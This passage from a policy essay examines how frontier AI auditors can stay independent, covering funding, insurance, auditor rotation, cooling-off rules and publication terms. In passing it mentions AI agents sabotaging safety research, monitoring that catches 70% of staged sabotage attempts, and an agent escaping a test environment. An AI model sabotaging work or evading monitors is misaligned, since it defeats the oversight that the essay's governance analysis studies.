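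Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, examined who audits nine high-risk fields, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and medical software. Public bodies tended to be more involved where mistakes could badly hurt outsiders, where the risks were uncertain, where the information was sensitive and where checking a company's claims was expensive. All four conditions apply to frontier AI. Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private firms under public oversight could review companies' governance and security, and run tests that need only a model's outputs.

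Their study describes who audits in each field but does not measure how well the audits work. Aviation may be safe because public officials inspect it closely, or because crashes are public and airlines learn from them. The division of labour is still sensible because it keeps the most sensitive information with officials, who can be bound by secrecy laws, and leaves more routine work to firms that can hire quickly.

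Stein and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees for this. If each employee cost a hypothetical $300,000 a year, 200 of them would cost $60 million a year, excluding computing costs. That is as much as the whole levy in the example above. A government could easily afford it, but its pay scales may not allow it to compete with developers' salaries. Stein and colleagues suggest combining public money with industry fees, which would make the budget less vulnerable to a single round of cuts.

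Political pressure would replace commercial pressure. A minister who has just announced a developer's new data centre may not welcome a report that its model is unsafe, and a government that uses the model in its own military has another reason to keep quiet. A government could also press for a harsh report to justify punishing a company that had criticised it. A fixed term for the body's head and a legal duty to publish would make both kinds of interference harder. In the fee model, these measures lower *q* for the head, whose job would otherwise depend on the minister.

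### Philanthropy

Donors pay for much of the independent work on frontier AI today. Brundage also founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI audits. By January 2026, it had raised $7.5 million and wanted $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). That budget is about $460,000 per person per year. At this rate, the $60 million from the invented levy would support about 130 people, so donors could probably fund a few good teams but would struggle to fund deep audits of every developer every year.

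AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free use of several companies' models and has taken donations from current and former employees below executive level. Its other donors include Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification organisations, and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance business. Both could gain if audits became standard, so they might well prefer research that finds more need for audits, though they have no obvious reason to want lenient ones.

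Relying on grants is also risky. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a post in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood kept operating by spending its savings. The drop may only mean that Redwood recorded a large multi-year grant all at once, as nonprofits often do, but an organisation with rent and salaries to pay needs to know when the next grant will come.

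Much of the money also comes through one funder, Coefficient Giving, which directs roughly 30% to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research, according to the same post. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the philanthropic organisation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The 30% to 40% share is for safety research in general and could be higher or lower for evaluators alone. A few funders also recur in the ICML map of evaluators' funders, which used different data.

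Some funders have documented ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky, the former head of Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's first large funding round in 2021 and, according to the post, is an observer on its board. He is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices and has an Anthropic researcher on its advisory board.

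It is unclear whether these ties have changed any grant or rating. The post's author found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, which a critic could attribute to Tallinn's money, but it has also lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic may also rank first because it has better safety practices than its competitors, and the ranking alone can't show which explanation is right.

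Comparing similar grant applicants would give better evidence. If evaluators that had criticised Anthropic lost their funding more often than equally capable ones that had criticised OpenAI, that would suggest influence. There are so few evaluators, though, that the comparison might never settle the question. Funders with ties to a developer could at least have someone else decide on grants to evaluators that assess that developer, which would be a very small burden.

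A funder could also influence applicants through what they expect it to want. The founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety project, wrote after it closed that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient Giving had turned down his request for $1 million, so he had reason to be disappointed, but other applicants probably think the same way. They may avoid work they think the funder would dislike, even if the funder would have supported it.

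Funding may become more concentrated. In January 2026, Anthropic's seven co-founders pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, without naming recipients. If some of that money reaches evaluators, their budgets will depend partly on the value of a company they assess.

More donors would make an evaluator less dependent on any one of them. METR has broadened its funding, and its donors now include the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large US foundation outside the usual group of AI safety funders. But METR still needs developers to give it access, and they have no legal duty to do so. Even when a donor's grant replaces the developer's fee, the developer can still end the work by withdrawing access, leaving a well-funded evaluator able to study only what is public.

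### Insurance

An insurer has a reason to want an accurate audit, because it pays if the audit is wrong. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, builds on this incentive in an essay for AI Frontiers. He proposes requiring frontier developers to carry liability insurance and having the insurers do the job that current bills give to independent verification organisations.

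Under the proposal, the government would set a minimum level of cover and check that insurers could pay claims. The insurer would assess the developer, using its own specialists or an outside evaluator, and could refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed a fault. The policy would cover the whole company for a year at a time. A new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights would prompt a fresh assessment. Insurers would have to disclose their assessments and would be liable for false ones, and the developer would get no legal immunity in return.

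Supporters of independent verification organisations often cite Underwriters Laboratories, a private certifier whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they were paying for buildings that burned down. But Weil argues that it earned its authority while it answered to those insurers. He prefers the model of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. US car insurers fund it to rate how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians, because they pay the claims when cars injure people. An insurer may also pay for safety measures that no single customer would buy. LawAI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner has little reason to pay for that added protection, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. An insurer that covered several AI developers might similarly fund research on safeguards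 that all of them could use.

The developer would still choose the insurer, and the insurer that most underestimates the risk will usually offer the cheapest policy. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing harm that uses up a $2 billion policy. The insurer would pay out $20 million a year on average. If it thinks the chance is 0.2% and charges $4 million, it loses $16 million a year on average. A lenient auditor would face no such loss. But the insurer might go decades without a claim, and until then its low price would look like good judgement.

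Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* points out that insurers also stand to gain from wider use of AI, because it gives them more to insure. That could make them impatient with delays, but it also gives them a reason to prevent accidents that would scare customers away.

Critics doubt that insurers can price AI risks. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer called the technology too much of a "black box". *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats this retreat as a lost opportunity, because insurers can reward careful companies with lower premiums and help turn good practice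 into common standards.

Weil replies that insurers have covered new risks before they had any record of losses, including satellite launches and nuclear reactors. Insurers charge more when they are unsure of a risk, which would give developers a reason to make their systems easier to examine. Some insurers already cover chatbot errors, and Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, but these policies are much narrower than one covering all the harm a frontier developer might cause.

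Cyber insurance is a closer but less encouraging precedent. LawAI explains that companies hid many attacks to protect their reputations, so insurers could not tell how common or costly they were. Attackers also kept changing their methods, which made past claims a poor guide. Insurers began with data breaches, where state laws already required companies to report at least some incidents. A law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents would therefore help insurers set prices, whoever paid for the audits.

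Weil concedes that catastrophes are a harder problem. Suppose the developer with the $2 billion policy also has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $200,000 because it can't lose more than $2 billion. A premium based on that figure would give the developer almost no reason to prevent the disaster, and the insurer would have almost no reason to hire an auditor to look for the risk.

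Several proposals would put more money at stake. Weil suggests making every frontier developer pay part of the cost of a catastrophe caused by any of them, as US nuclear operators do after an accident. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn regular payments but can lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover the largest losses and charge developers according to their risk, which would let it reward safer practices without an insurer in between. Trout acknowledges that even a government could not compensate anyone for human extinction.

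Weil's last argument is that the same precautions, such as better security and closer monitoring of AI agents, would both prevent ordinary claims and make a catastrophe less likely. This is plausible for stolen weights or an agent that breaks out of a test environment, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face. It is less plausible for a model that behaves well for years and does serious harm only once people have given it much more power, because such a model would produce no small claims for insurers to learn from. Weil would keep direct public oversight for the risks that premiums don't reflect.

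## Rotating auditors and limiting job moves

An auditor that an outside body appoints and a pooled fund pays can still grow too close to a developer if it stays for ten years. Rotation rules limit how long an auditor may stay, and cooling-off rules limit how soon people may move between an auditor and a developer it audits. They address different ties:

| Rule | Tie it weakens | Tie it leaves |
|---|---|---|
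| The audit firm must change | The firm's income from one developer | The firm's wish to win other developers as clients; its staff's hopes of a job |
| The lead auditor must change | The leader's friendships and past decisions | The firm's income |
| People must wait before changing sides | Hopes of a job; loyalty to a former employer | The firm's income; friendships |

A new lead auditor did not approve last year's borderline decisions, so has less reason to defend them. But a firm that fears losing a client can put the same pressure on the new lead auditor as on the old one. At a small evaluator, the new lead auditor may also have the same friends at the developer.

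### The income at risk under a fixed term

In the fee model's invented example, the auditor's expected loss from an adverse report was $10 million because it could lose five more years of work. If a rotation rule leaves it only one more year, the expected loss falls to 0.5 × $4 million × 1 = $2 million. Exposure of a false clean report would then have to cost the auditor $20 million, instead of $100 million, for honest reporting to be in its financial interest.

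Most of this benefit comes late. Under a six-year limit, the auditor still has five years of work to lose when it delivers its first report, so its expected loss is the full $10 million. That loss falls by $2 million a year and reaches zero with the sixth report. The auditor is therefore under the most pressure in its first years, when it is also deciding what it will accept from the developer in later years.

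Guaranteeing an auditor's term would help more than limiting it. If the auditor kept the work for all six years whatever it reported, and could not stay for a seventh, it would lose no work from that developer by issuing an adverse report. Someone other than the developer would then need the power to dismiss an incompetent auditor.

The auditor may still want to please other developers. Suppose it hopes to win a five-year contract worth $20 million from one of them, and a reputation for harshness would cut its chances from 50% to 30%. The expected loss is 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million, twice what it stands to lose with its present client a year before it leaves. Rotation adds to this pressure by making every audit firm look for new clients regularly, unless an outside body assigns the clients.

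### What a new auditor has to learn

Someone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems would probably have missed at least one of the weaknesses METR found there. A new audit firm starts without that knowledge. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an auditor finds 50% of serious faults in its first year, 65% in its second and 80% in each year after that. A firm that is never replaced will keep finding 80%. Changing firms every five years gives an average of 71%, and changing every two years gives 57.5%.

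If the permanent auditor withheld more than 11% of the faults it found, readers would learn about more faults from auditors that were replaced every five years and reported everything. With two-year terms, the permanent auditor would have to withhold more than 28%. Very short terms are therefore hard to justify unless long-serving auditors withhold a large share of the faults they find.

Technical knowledge probably goes out of date faster in AI than in accounting, so a departing AI auditor may take less lasting knowledge with it. Knowledge of how the developer works, such as which manager can actually stop a release, stays useful for longer.

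Rotation also exposes a developer's secrets to more outsiders, some of whom will go on to audit its competitors. Brundage and colleagues note that developers who share an auditor may worry about information leaking between them. When there are few auditors, rotation makes it almost certain that developers will eventually share one.

### Evidence from company accounts

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires audit firms to change the partner in charge of a listed company's audit at least every five years. The EU adopted its own partner rule in 2006, and in 2014 it also limited how long a firm could audit the same company, normally to ten years. *Investors' Perceptions on Mandatory Auditor Rotation*, a thesis from the University of Minho, traces these changes. The US accounting regulator also considered firm rotation, but dropped it after opposition in Congress in 2013.

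*Empirical evidence* (Pettinicchio, 2020) sets out the case for and against using two kinds of auditor rotation together. Using both brings in a new perspective more often and may make the outgoing auditor more critical. But auditors may put less effort into understanding a client they will soon leave.

Italy has required companies to change audit firms since 1975, which makes it a good place to measure the effects. In *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, Cameran, Marra and Pettinicchio (2015) found that outgoing firms charged 7% more than normal in their final year, although they did not reduce their effort. Incoming firms charged 16% less than normal and worked 17% more hours in the first year, so they earned roughly 28% less per hour. Their later fees were above normal and more than made up for the discount.

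Rotation may therefore encourage low-balling, which is another reason to guarantee an AI auditor's term or to have an outside body set the fee.

Cameran and colleagues also found that the quality of companies' reported earnings was lower in the first three years after a change of auditor than later in the auditor's tenure. They concluded that the Italian evidence does not support compulsory rotation. The finding fits the idea that new auditors lack knowledge of the client. But it compares early and late years under a rotation rule, so it can't show what earnings quality would have been in the late years if auditors could have stayed indefinitely. An auditor near the end of a fixed term should do better work because it knows the client well and has little future income to lose.

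By contrast, an earlier draft of *Audit firm rotation, audit fees and audit quality* (Corbella, Florio and colleagues, 2015), which also studied the Italian rule, found that audit quality improved after a change of firm, adjusting for differences in fees. It measured quality by abnormal working capital accruals, which are short-term sums recorded before cash changes hands that a company's normal business doesn't explain. Large ones can mean that managers have adjusted the profits, or just that the company had an unusual year. Because such measures are so indirect, the Italian evidence gives little reason to expect rotation to make quality much better or much worse.

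Mandatory rotation also doesn't necessarily spread work among more firms. Audit Analytics' *Auditor Changes and Audit Fees in Italy* found that 11 of 100 large and medium-sized listed companies changed auditor between 2016 and 2017, seven of them after reaching Italy's nine-year limit. PwC, already one of the world's four largest accounting firms, gained six clients and lost one.

### Florida's single change of accreditor

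In March 2022, Florida's legislature passed a bill that would make public colleges change accreditors at the end of every accreditation cycle, which can last up to ten years, as WUFT (2022) reported. At the time, all 40 of the state's public colleges had the same accreditor, now called the Commission on Colleges and Universities (CCU).

Supporters gave more than one reason for the law. DFI (2025), a conservative policy group, told the federal Department of Education that the law aimed to raise quality by breaking up a monopoly. In *Governor Ron DeSantis Signs Bill to Reform Higher Education in Florida* (2022), the Florida Governor's Office said the law removed the "stranglehold" of faculty unions and accreditors.

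Inside Higher Ed reported that the law probably grew out of a dispute with CCU, which had raised concerns about an attempt to stop professors from testifying against the state in a voting-rights case. CCU had also asked whether the state's education commissioner had a conflict of interest when he sought the presidency of Florida State University. The monopoly was real, but if a state makes its colleges leave an accreditor soon after the accreditor raises concerns like these, the next one has a reason to keep quiet.

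Florida never put regular rotation into practice. By 2023, the law required colleges to change accreditors only once. The version in the Florida Senate's *Postsecondary education institution accreditation* (2025) also lets a college stay with its current accreditor if no other accreditor has accepted it as a candidate by its next review. The section expires at the end of 2032. According to the Florida House of Representatives' *Final Bill Analysis* (2026), a further amendment, in force since July 2026, lets colleges choose accreditors other than the older regional ones if federal and state authorities approve the new accreditor.

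Another part of the law probably harms independence more than one change of accreditor could help it. A college can sue an accreditor over "retaliatory or adverse action" and seek damages equal to the federal student aid the college received. For a large university, that could be far more than it pays in dues. If developers could sue their auditors on similar terms, a small auditor might not dare to publish an adverse finding.

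So far, the results show mainly that changing accreditor takes time:

- The University of North Florida applied for federal permission in January 2023. Nearly two years later, it was still waiting and had just sent the Department more than 1,000 pages of documents.
- The College of the Florida Keys (2026) completed its move to the Higher Learning Commission on 1 July 2026, after holding both accreditations since November 2025.
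- The University of Florida got permission to start the same commission's accelerated process in November 2025 and expected it to take 18 to 24 months, according to the University of Florida's *Accreditation Status*.

The University of Central Florida announced that it has also gained accreditation from the Higher Learning Commission, becoming the first university in the state system to do so. None of this shows whether teaching has improved or whether the new accreditor is stricter. The Higher Learning Commission is an established accreditor of about 1,000 colleges, so these moves are not obvious attempts to find a lax one.

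The effect on the old accreditor may matter more. DeSantis backs a new accreditor, the Commission for Public Higher Education (CPHE). Each of its six founding university systems chose one of its first six directors, according to the Florida House of Representatives' *Bill Analysis* (2026), so the assessed parties govern it directly. Blake (2026), in *Aspiring Accreditor Approves First Institution*, reported that CPHE approved Florida Polytechnic University in October. CPHE lacks federal recognition, so the university is keeping its CCU accreditation for now. At least ten colleges, all accredited by CCU, have told CPHE that they intend to seek its approval.

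CCU is due to vote on new standards on 7 December 2026. Rainwater (2026) writes in *Accreditation Body Will Soon Vote on Disastrous Proposed Standards* that the draft largely drops specific requirements, such as having enough full-time teachers, and reduces teachers' "primary responsibility" for the curriculum to "input". Rainwater thinks CCU is trying to stop southern colleges from leaving for CPHE. Rainwater (2026) also points out in *Race to the Bottom Continues with Revised SACSCOC Accreditation Standards* that the president of Florida Polytechnic co-chaired the committee that produced the first draft.

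Rainwater wrote on the blog of a professors' association that is campaigning against part of the draft. Still, the timing supports the concern that an assessor may relax its standards to keep clients from leaving, much as Chilean testing stations did before a competitor opened.

A rotation rule for AI auditors should stop developers from dropping an auditor early to escape criticism. Federal guidance on college accreditors offers a model. According to Higher Ed Dive, it barred colleges from switching if an accreditor had sanctioned them in the previous two years. But it let other colleges switch simply because they objected to their accreditor's standards, and an AI rule should not allow that.

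### A schedule for six developers and four auditors

Rotation is hardest to arrange where few firms can do the work. Suppose there are six developers, A to F, and four auditors, W to Z. W and X have enough staff for two developers each, while Y and Z can each take one. The auditors change every three years, and no developer gets the same auditor twice in nine years:

| Developer | 2027–29 | 2030–32 | 2033–35 |
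|---|---|---|---|
| A | W | X | Y |
| B | W | Y | X |
| C | X | W | Z |
| D | X | Z | W |
| E | Y | W | X |
| F | Z | X | W |

The schedule works, but it has no spare capacity. If Z withdraws at the end of 2029, the other three can audit only five developers, and D has no auditor for 2030. The rule would bar X, which knows D best, from staying even if X hired more people. W or Y would have to expand, and if W took D, it would be auditing half the industry.

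The appointing body could let X stay at D for one more year, publish the reason and have another team repeat some of its tests. It could also pay for a reserve team to replace any auditor that withdrew, and that team could do back-checks in the meantime. A reserve team of six would cost about $2.8 million a year, based on AVERI's budget of about $460,000 per person.

All six developers also change auditors in the same year, so every audit is at its weakest at once. Staggering the changes would avoid this but would need more spare staff, because an auditor at capacity can't take on a new developer until it finishes with an old one. Two developers could sometimes avoid the extra staffing by swapping auditors.

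Scarcity has one advantage. A developer that wants to dismiss a strict auditor early will struggle to find another with room for it.

Auditors still depend heavily on each client's fees. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to stay below 15%, and this market has only six, so the auditor would also need work outside it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher threshold.

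### The cooling-off period that California dropped

Rotating audit firms does not stop their staff from hoping to work for the developer. According to AGORA's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* (2025), an early draft of AB 1405, a California bill to register AI auditors, would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of completing its audit. The draft would have expressly overridden the state's usual protection of people's freedom to change jobs. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) gave the purpose as preventing "possible collusion".

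The version that became law in September 2026 has no such waiting period, so auditors can start job talks with the company the day after they finish an audit. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), people conducting an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company "while participating in the audit". The ban during the audit is broader than the early draft's, which covered only accepting a job. It would apply to someone in the position of the METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic during an assessment, if the law covered that assessment. The law covers only audits needed to comply with state law, and auditors don't have to register until 2029.

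The opponents whose letters the committee quoted in 2025 objected to whistleblower rules and the immaturity of AI auditing, not to the waiting period, so their letters don't explain why legislators removed it. The law lets the state agency in charge adopt further independence standards, so the agency could bring back a waiting period, but without the express override that was in the draft.

A 12-month wait before joining the developer would reduce an auditor's temptation to write a lenient report, but not remove it. Suppose an auditor earns $300,000 a year and could earn $900,000 at the developer for the next four years. If a harsh report would cut the chance of an offer from 30% to 10%, it would cost the auditor 0.2 × $600,000 × 4 = $480,000 on average. Waiting a year leaves three years at the higher salary and reduces that cost to $360,000. The temptation may fall further in practice, because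 a grateful manager may have left by then and a developer can't easily promise a job so far ahead.

The wait also costs the auditor $600,000 in lost pay if the offer comes, and people who foresee this may never join an audit firm. A rule covering only the developers a person has audited would deter far fewer recruits than one covering every frontier developer. Under the narrower rule, someone at W in the schedule above who had audited A and B would have to wait a year to join either but could join the other four at once. The 12-month wait could reasonably apply only to people who lead audits or decide on their conclusions, while junior staff could move once the audit ends.

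AB 1405 is stricter about people moving from developers to auditors. An auditor may not assign someone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions, but they suggest that recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical task where a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts. The California law would probably rule this out for the systems those employees had worked on, which are the ones they know best, though the audit team could still interview them.

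## What auditors and developers publish

Better rules on pay, appointments and job moves make honest audits more likely, but a customer deciding whether to rely on a particular audit has to judge it from what the auditor and developer have published.

### Five things they can make public

Take an invented finding. A developer's safety framework promises that its monitoring software will catch at least 95% of attempts by internal AI agents to sabotage its work. An auditor stages 200 attempts, and the software catches 140, or 70%. An engineer also tells the auditor that the team has known about the weakness since spring. The public could see any of five things:

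- The conclusion, that the software falls short of the promise, lets outsiders compare the audit with the developer's own statements. It doesn't show how good the evidence is.
- The full report, with the staged attempts and the scoring, lets another specialist check whether the evidence supports the conclusion.
- A statement of scope and access tells readers what a clean result could have missed, such as models the auditor never saw.
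- A list of conflicts of interest tells readers whose judgement to check most carefully.
- The developer's response shows whether it disputes the finding or says it has fixed the fault, which gives the next auditor something to test.

An accurate conclusion can still mislead readers if it is all they see. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company estimated a speed-up just under double and said it might plausibly have been more than double. METR, which read both versions, thought that describing the speed-up as roughly double would have been more informative.

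Publishing the evidence also lets outsiders judge the auditor. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that if evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell which of them investigated well, and developers can more easily get away with hiring friendly ones. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, which Cotra worked on, described its methods in an appendix but left out the prompts and code. Readers could judge the evidence for themselves but could not repeat the analysis exactly.

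### What accreditors publish in the US and Europe

US federal regulations require an accreditor to publish which colleges it accredits, when it will next review each one, and the names and affiliations of the people on its decision-making bodies. If it puts a college on probation or withdraws accreditation, it must tell the public within one business day of telling the college. After a withdrawal, it must also publish a brief summary of its reasons and any comments from the college.

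The regulations don't require accreditors to publish the reviewers' report or the self-study. WSCUC publishes its review teams' reports and decision letters, so Ithaka S+R could analyse ten years of them. Many other accreditors publish the decision and perhaps a short notice, and let the college decide whether to release the rest.

WSCUC often orders a special visit to a college whose accreditation it has renewed without a formal concern. If an accreditor published its decisions but not such orders, readers could not tell that college from one with nothing to fix.

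European agencies are supposed to publish much more. The *Standards and Guidelines for Quality Assurance in the European Higher Education Area*, which education ministers adopted in 2015, say that "full reports by the experts should be published", together with any formal decision. The guidelines recommend that a report cover the evidence, analysis and experts involved as well as the conclusions, and that the college be allowed to correct factual errors before publication. An agency that ignores the standards risks its place on the European register of quality assurance agencies. The register also runs a public database of reports.

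Publication can make reviews less candid. A college that expects journalists to read the reviewers' report may tell the reviewers less, and reviewers may soften their wording to spare colleagues. Under the European rule, readers can at least spot softened wording by comparing it with the evidence in the same document.

### Whether publication changes behaviour

European agencies and US accreditors differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of publication. Places that started or stopped publishing provide better tests.

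Wales stopped publishing tables of secondary schools' exam results in 2001, while England continued. Burgess, Wilson and Worth (2013), in *A natural experiment in school accountability*, found that Welsh pupils' results then fell behind those of similar pupils in England by a total of nearly two exam grades per pupil across all subjects. The best-performing quarter of schools seemed unaffected. This is fairly strong evidence that publication puts useful pressure on weak institutions, although some of the English advantage could have come from teaching to the test.

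In 1998, Los Angeles County began making restaurants display a hygiene grade in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) reported that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the data and found no convincing effect on illness. A salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across southern California before grading began, so they would have fallen anyway.

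Restaurant inspection scores in Los Angeles also bunched just above the cut-off for an A. Some restaurants probably cleaned up just enough to get one, but some inspectors may have been reluctant to give a B that would be displayed in the window. An AI auditor would feel the same reluctance, because a published failure harms a developer more than a private one and so gives it more reason to replace the auditor. In the fee model, publication raises both the chance that a false report is exposed (*p*) and the chance that the auditor loses the client after an honest report (*q*). Publication therefore works best when someone other than the developer appoints the auditor.

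School tables and restaurant grades also work partly because people can compare one institution with another. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told a conference in October that AI results are hard to compare because evaluators use inconsistent methods (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Full reports on five developers would be of limited use to a customer if each auditor had tested something different.

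There is little evidence on how publication affects AI developers. In May 2026, METR expected Anthropic to publish changes to its February report, but private criticism may have been enough to prompt the changes. Publication may also help developers learn from one another. Cotra says researchers at AI companies read other companies' risk reports to learn how to train and monitor models, but usually find too little detail to copy.

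### What Anthropic may redact

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. The Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, sets out the terms:

- At the lowest tier, evaluators get what Anthropic thinks they need for a narrow question, and publish with its approval.
- At the middle tier, they get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can have certain categories of information removed, and the evaluators can say publicly whether they think the removal was justified.
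- At the top tier, they get access like an employee's, with the same publication rights as the middle tier. METR is the only evaluator there so far.

Under these terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, but it makes the final decision on whether a passage falls into one of the protected categories. METR keeps the right to state how much access it had.

Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture, have narrower rights to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, so the evaluator with the clearest financial conflict currently has less freedom to publish than the one that says it takes no payment. It would make more sense for the paid evaluator to have more freedom.

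METR published its autumn reports under two sets of terms. Under one, which covered a review published on 20 October, Anthropic could veto publication or remove any part. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic reviewed their draft. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They gave little credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training, which is a fairly unwelcome finding for a company that could have blocked publication.

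For the same review, the reviewers read a private version of Anthropic's report. It included examples, redacted from the public version, of worrying behaviour by Anthropic's models and of how the company's monitoring had responded. After reading them, the reviewers thought that two routes to sabotaging safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They recommended that the company release four of the items it had removed.

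For the two reports of 5 November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions freely, including an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence that readers can't tell whether the missing part supports a higher or lower estimate.

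Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

### What OpenAI may withhold

Apollo Research will publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, including the questions it could not assess. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may explain how the cuts affect what readers can conclude.

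The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report that. The rule has a decent justification, because employees make mistakes and a stray remark can look like company policy in print. But it also lets OpenAI delay or decline confirmation of remarks that would embarrass it, and readers who learn only that OpenAI declined won't know what the employee said.

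Apollo Research calls its right to describe the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot. On 4 December, less than three weeks after the announcement, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, possibly so much that Apollo would be unable to answer its main questions. This disclosure is already useful because, if Apollo later reports that it found no subversion, readers will know to ask whether it could have found any.

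OpenAI also lists "responsible disclosure periods" among its rules for assessors. In computer security, the term means giving a company time to fix a weakness before anyone publishes it. Such a delay is reasonable if it has a fixed end.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, with much more detailed publication rules. Under the law passed by the Illinois General Assembly, the audit report must describe the methods used, the kind of information the auditor reviewed and any material departure from the Act's requirements on safety frameworks. It must also name the people involved and list their conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a copy "with appropriate redactions".

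The developer may remove only what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It may not remove a finding just because it is embarrassing. It has to describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

The developer decides what to redact, and the state normally gets the same redacted copy as the public. The publication rule doesn't require the developer to give officials the unredacted report. Legislators evidently expected that officials might obtain one anyway, perhaps during an investigation, because the Act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom of information requests. The publication rule also allows the developer to impose confidentiality requirements on the auditor, which might prevent the auditor from correcting an overly favorable summary. The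 main protection against such a summary is a separate ban on materially misleading statements about compliance, which excuses statements the developer made reasonably and in good faith.

The Act also does not require the developer to publish a response to the findings. A reader might learn that the monitoring software failed its test, then have to wait a year to find out whether anyone fixed it.

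### One finding under six sets of rules

The invented finding about monitoring software has four parts: the conclusion, the 70% figure, the method that got past the software, and the engineer's remark. The method would help an attacker, so almost any set of rules should allow someone to remove it. The rules treat the other parts very differently.

| Rules | What the public would probably see | What could stay hidden |
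|---|---|---|
| Common US accreditation practice | That the developer kept its approval, or a short notice if it received a formal sanction | The figure, the method and the remark |
| European higher education standards | The full report and the decision | The method, if the experts leave it out for safety |
| Anthropic's lowest tier | Whatever Anthropic approves | Everything |
| METR's October terms at Anthropic | The conclusion, and METR's view of any cuts | The method, and anything else Anthropic places in a protected category |
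| Apollo Research's terms at OpenAI | The conclusion, and how any cuts weaken it | The method, possibly the figure, and the remark unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds other proof |
| Illinois law from 2028 | The developer's summary and a redacted report, with reasons for the cuts | The method, and other details the developer can justify removing |

The engineer's remark may be the most important part, because it suggests that the developer kept making a promise it knew was false. In an audit of OpenAI, Apollo would probably need a dated message or test result to publish such a remark. Under the Illinois law, the developer would struggle to claim the remark as a trade secret, but that matters only if the auditor includes it in the report.

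The Illinois audit would cover this finding only because the 95% promise is in the developer's safety framework, which the Act requires the developer to follow. If the promise were only in a blog post, the auditor might have no reason to test it.

### Whether disclosing a conflict cures it

Readers can discount an auditor's opinion for conflicts of interest only if they know about them. Publishing the conflicts might not solve the problem, though, if readers discount too little or if disclosure changes what the auditor writes.

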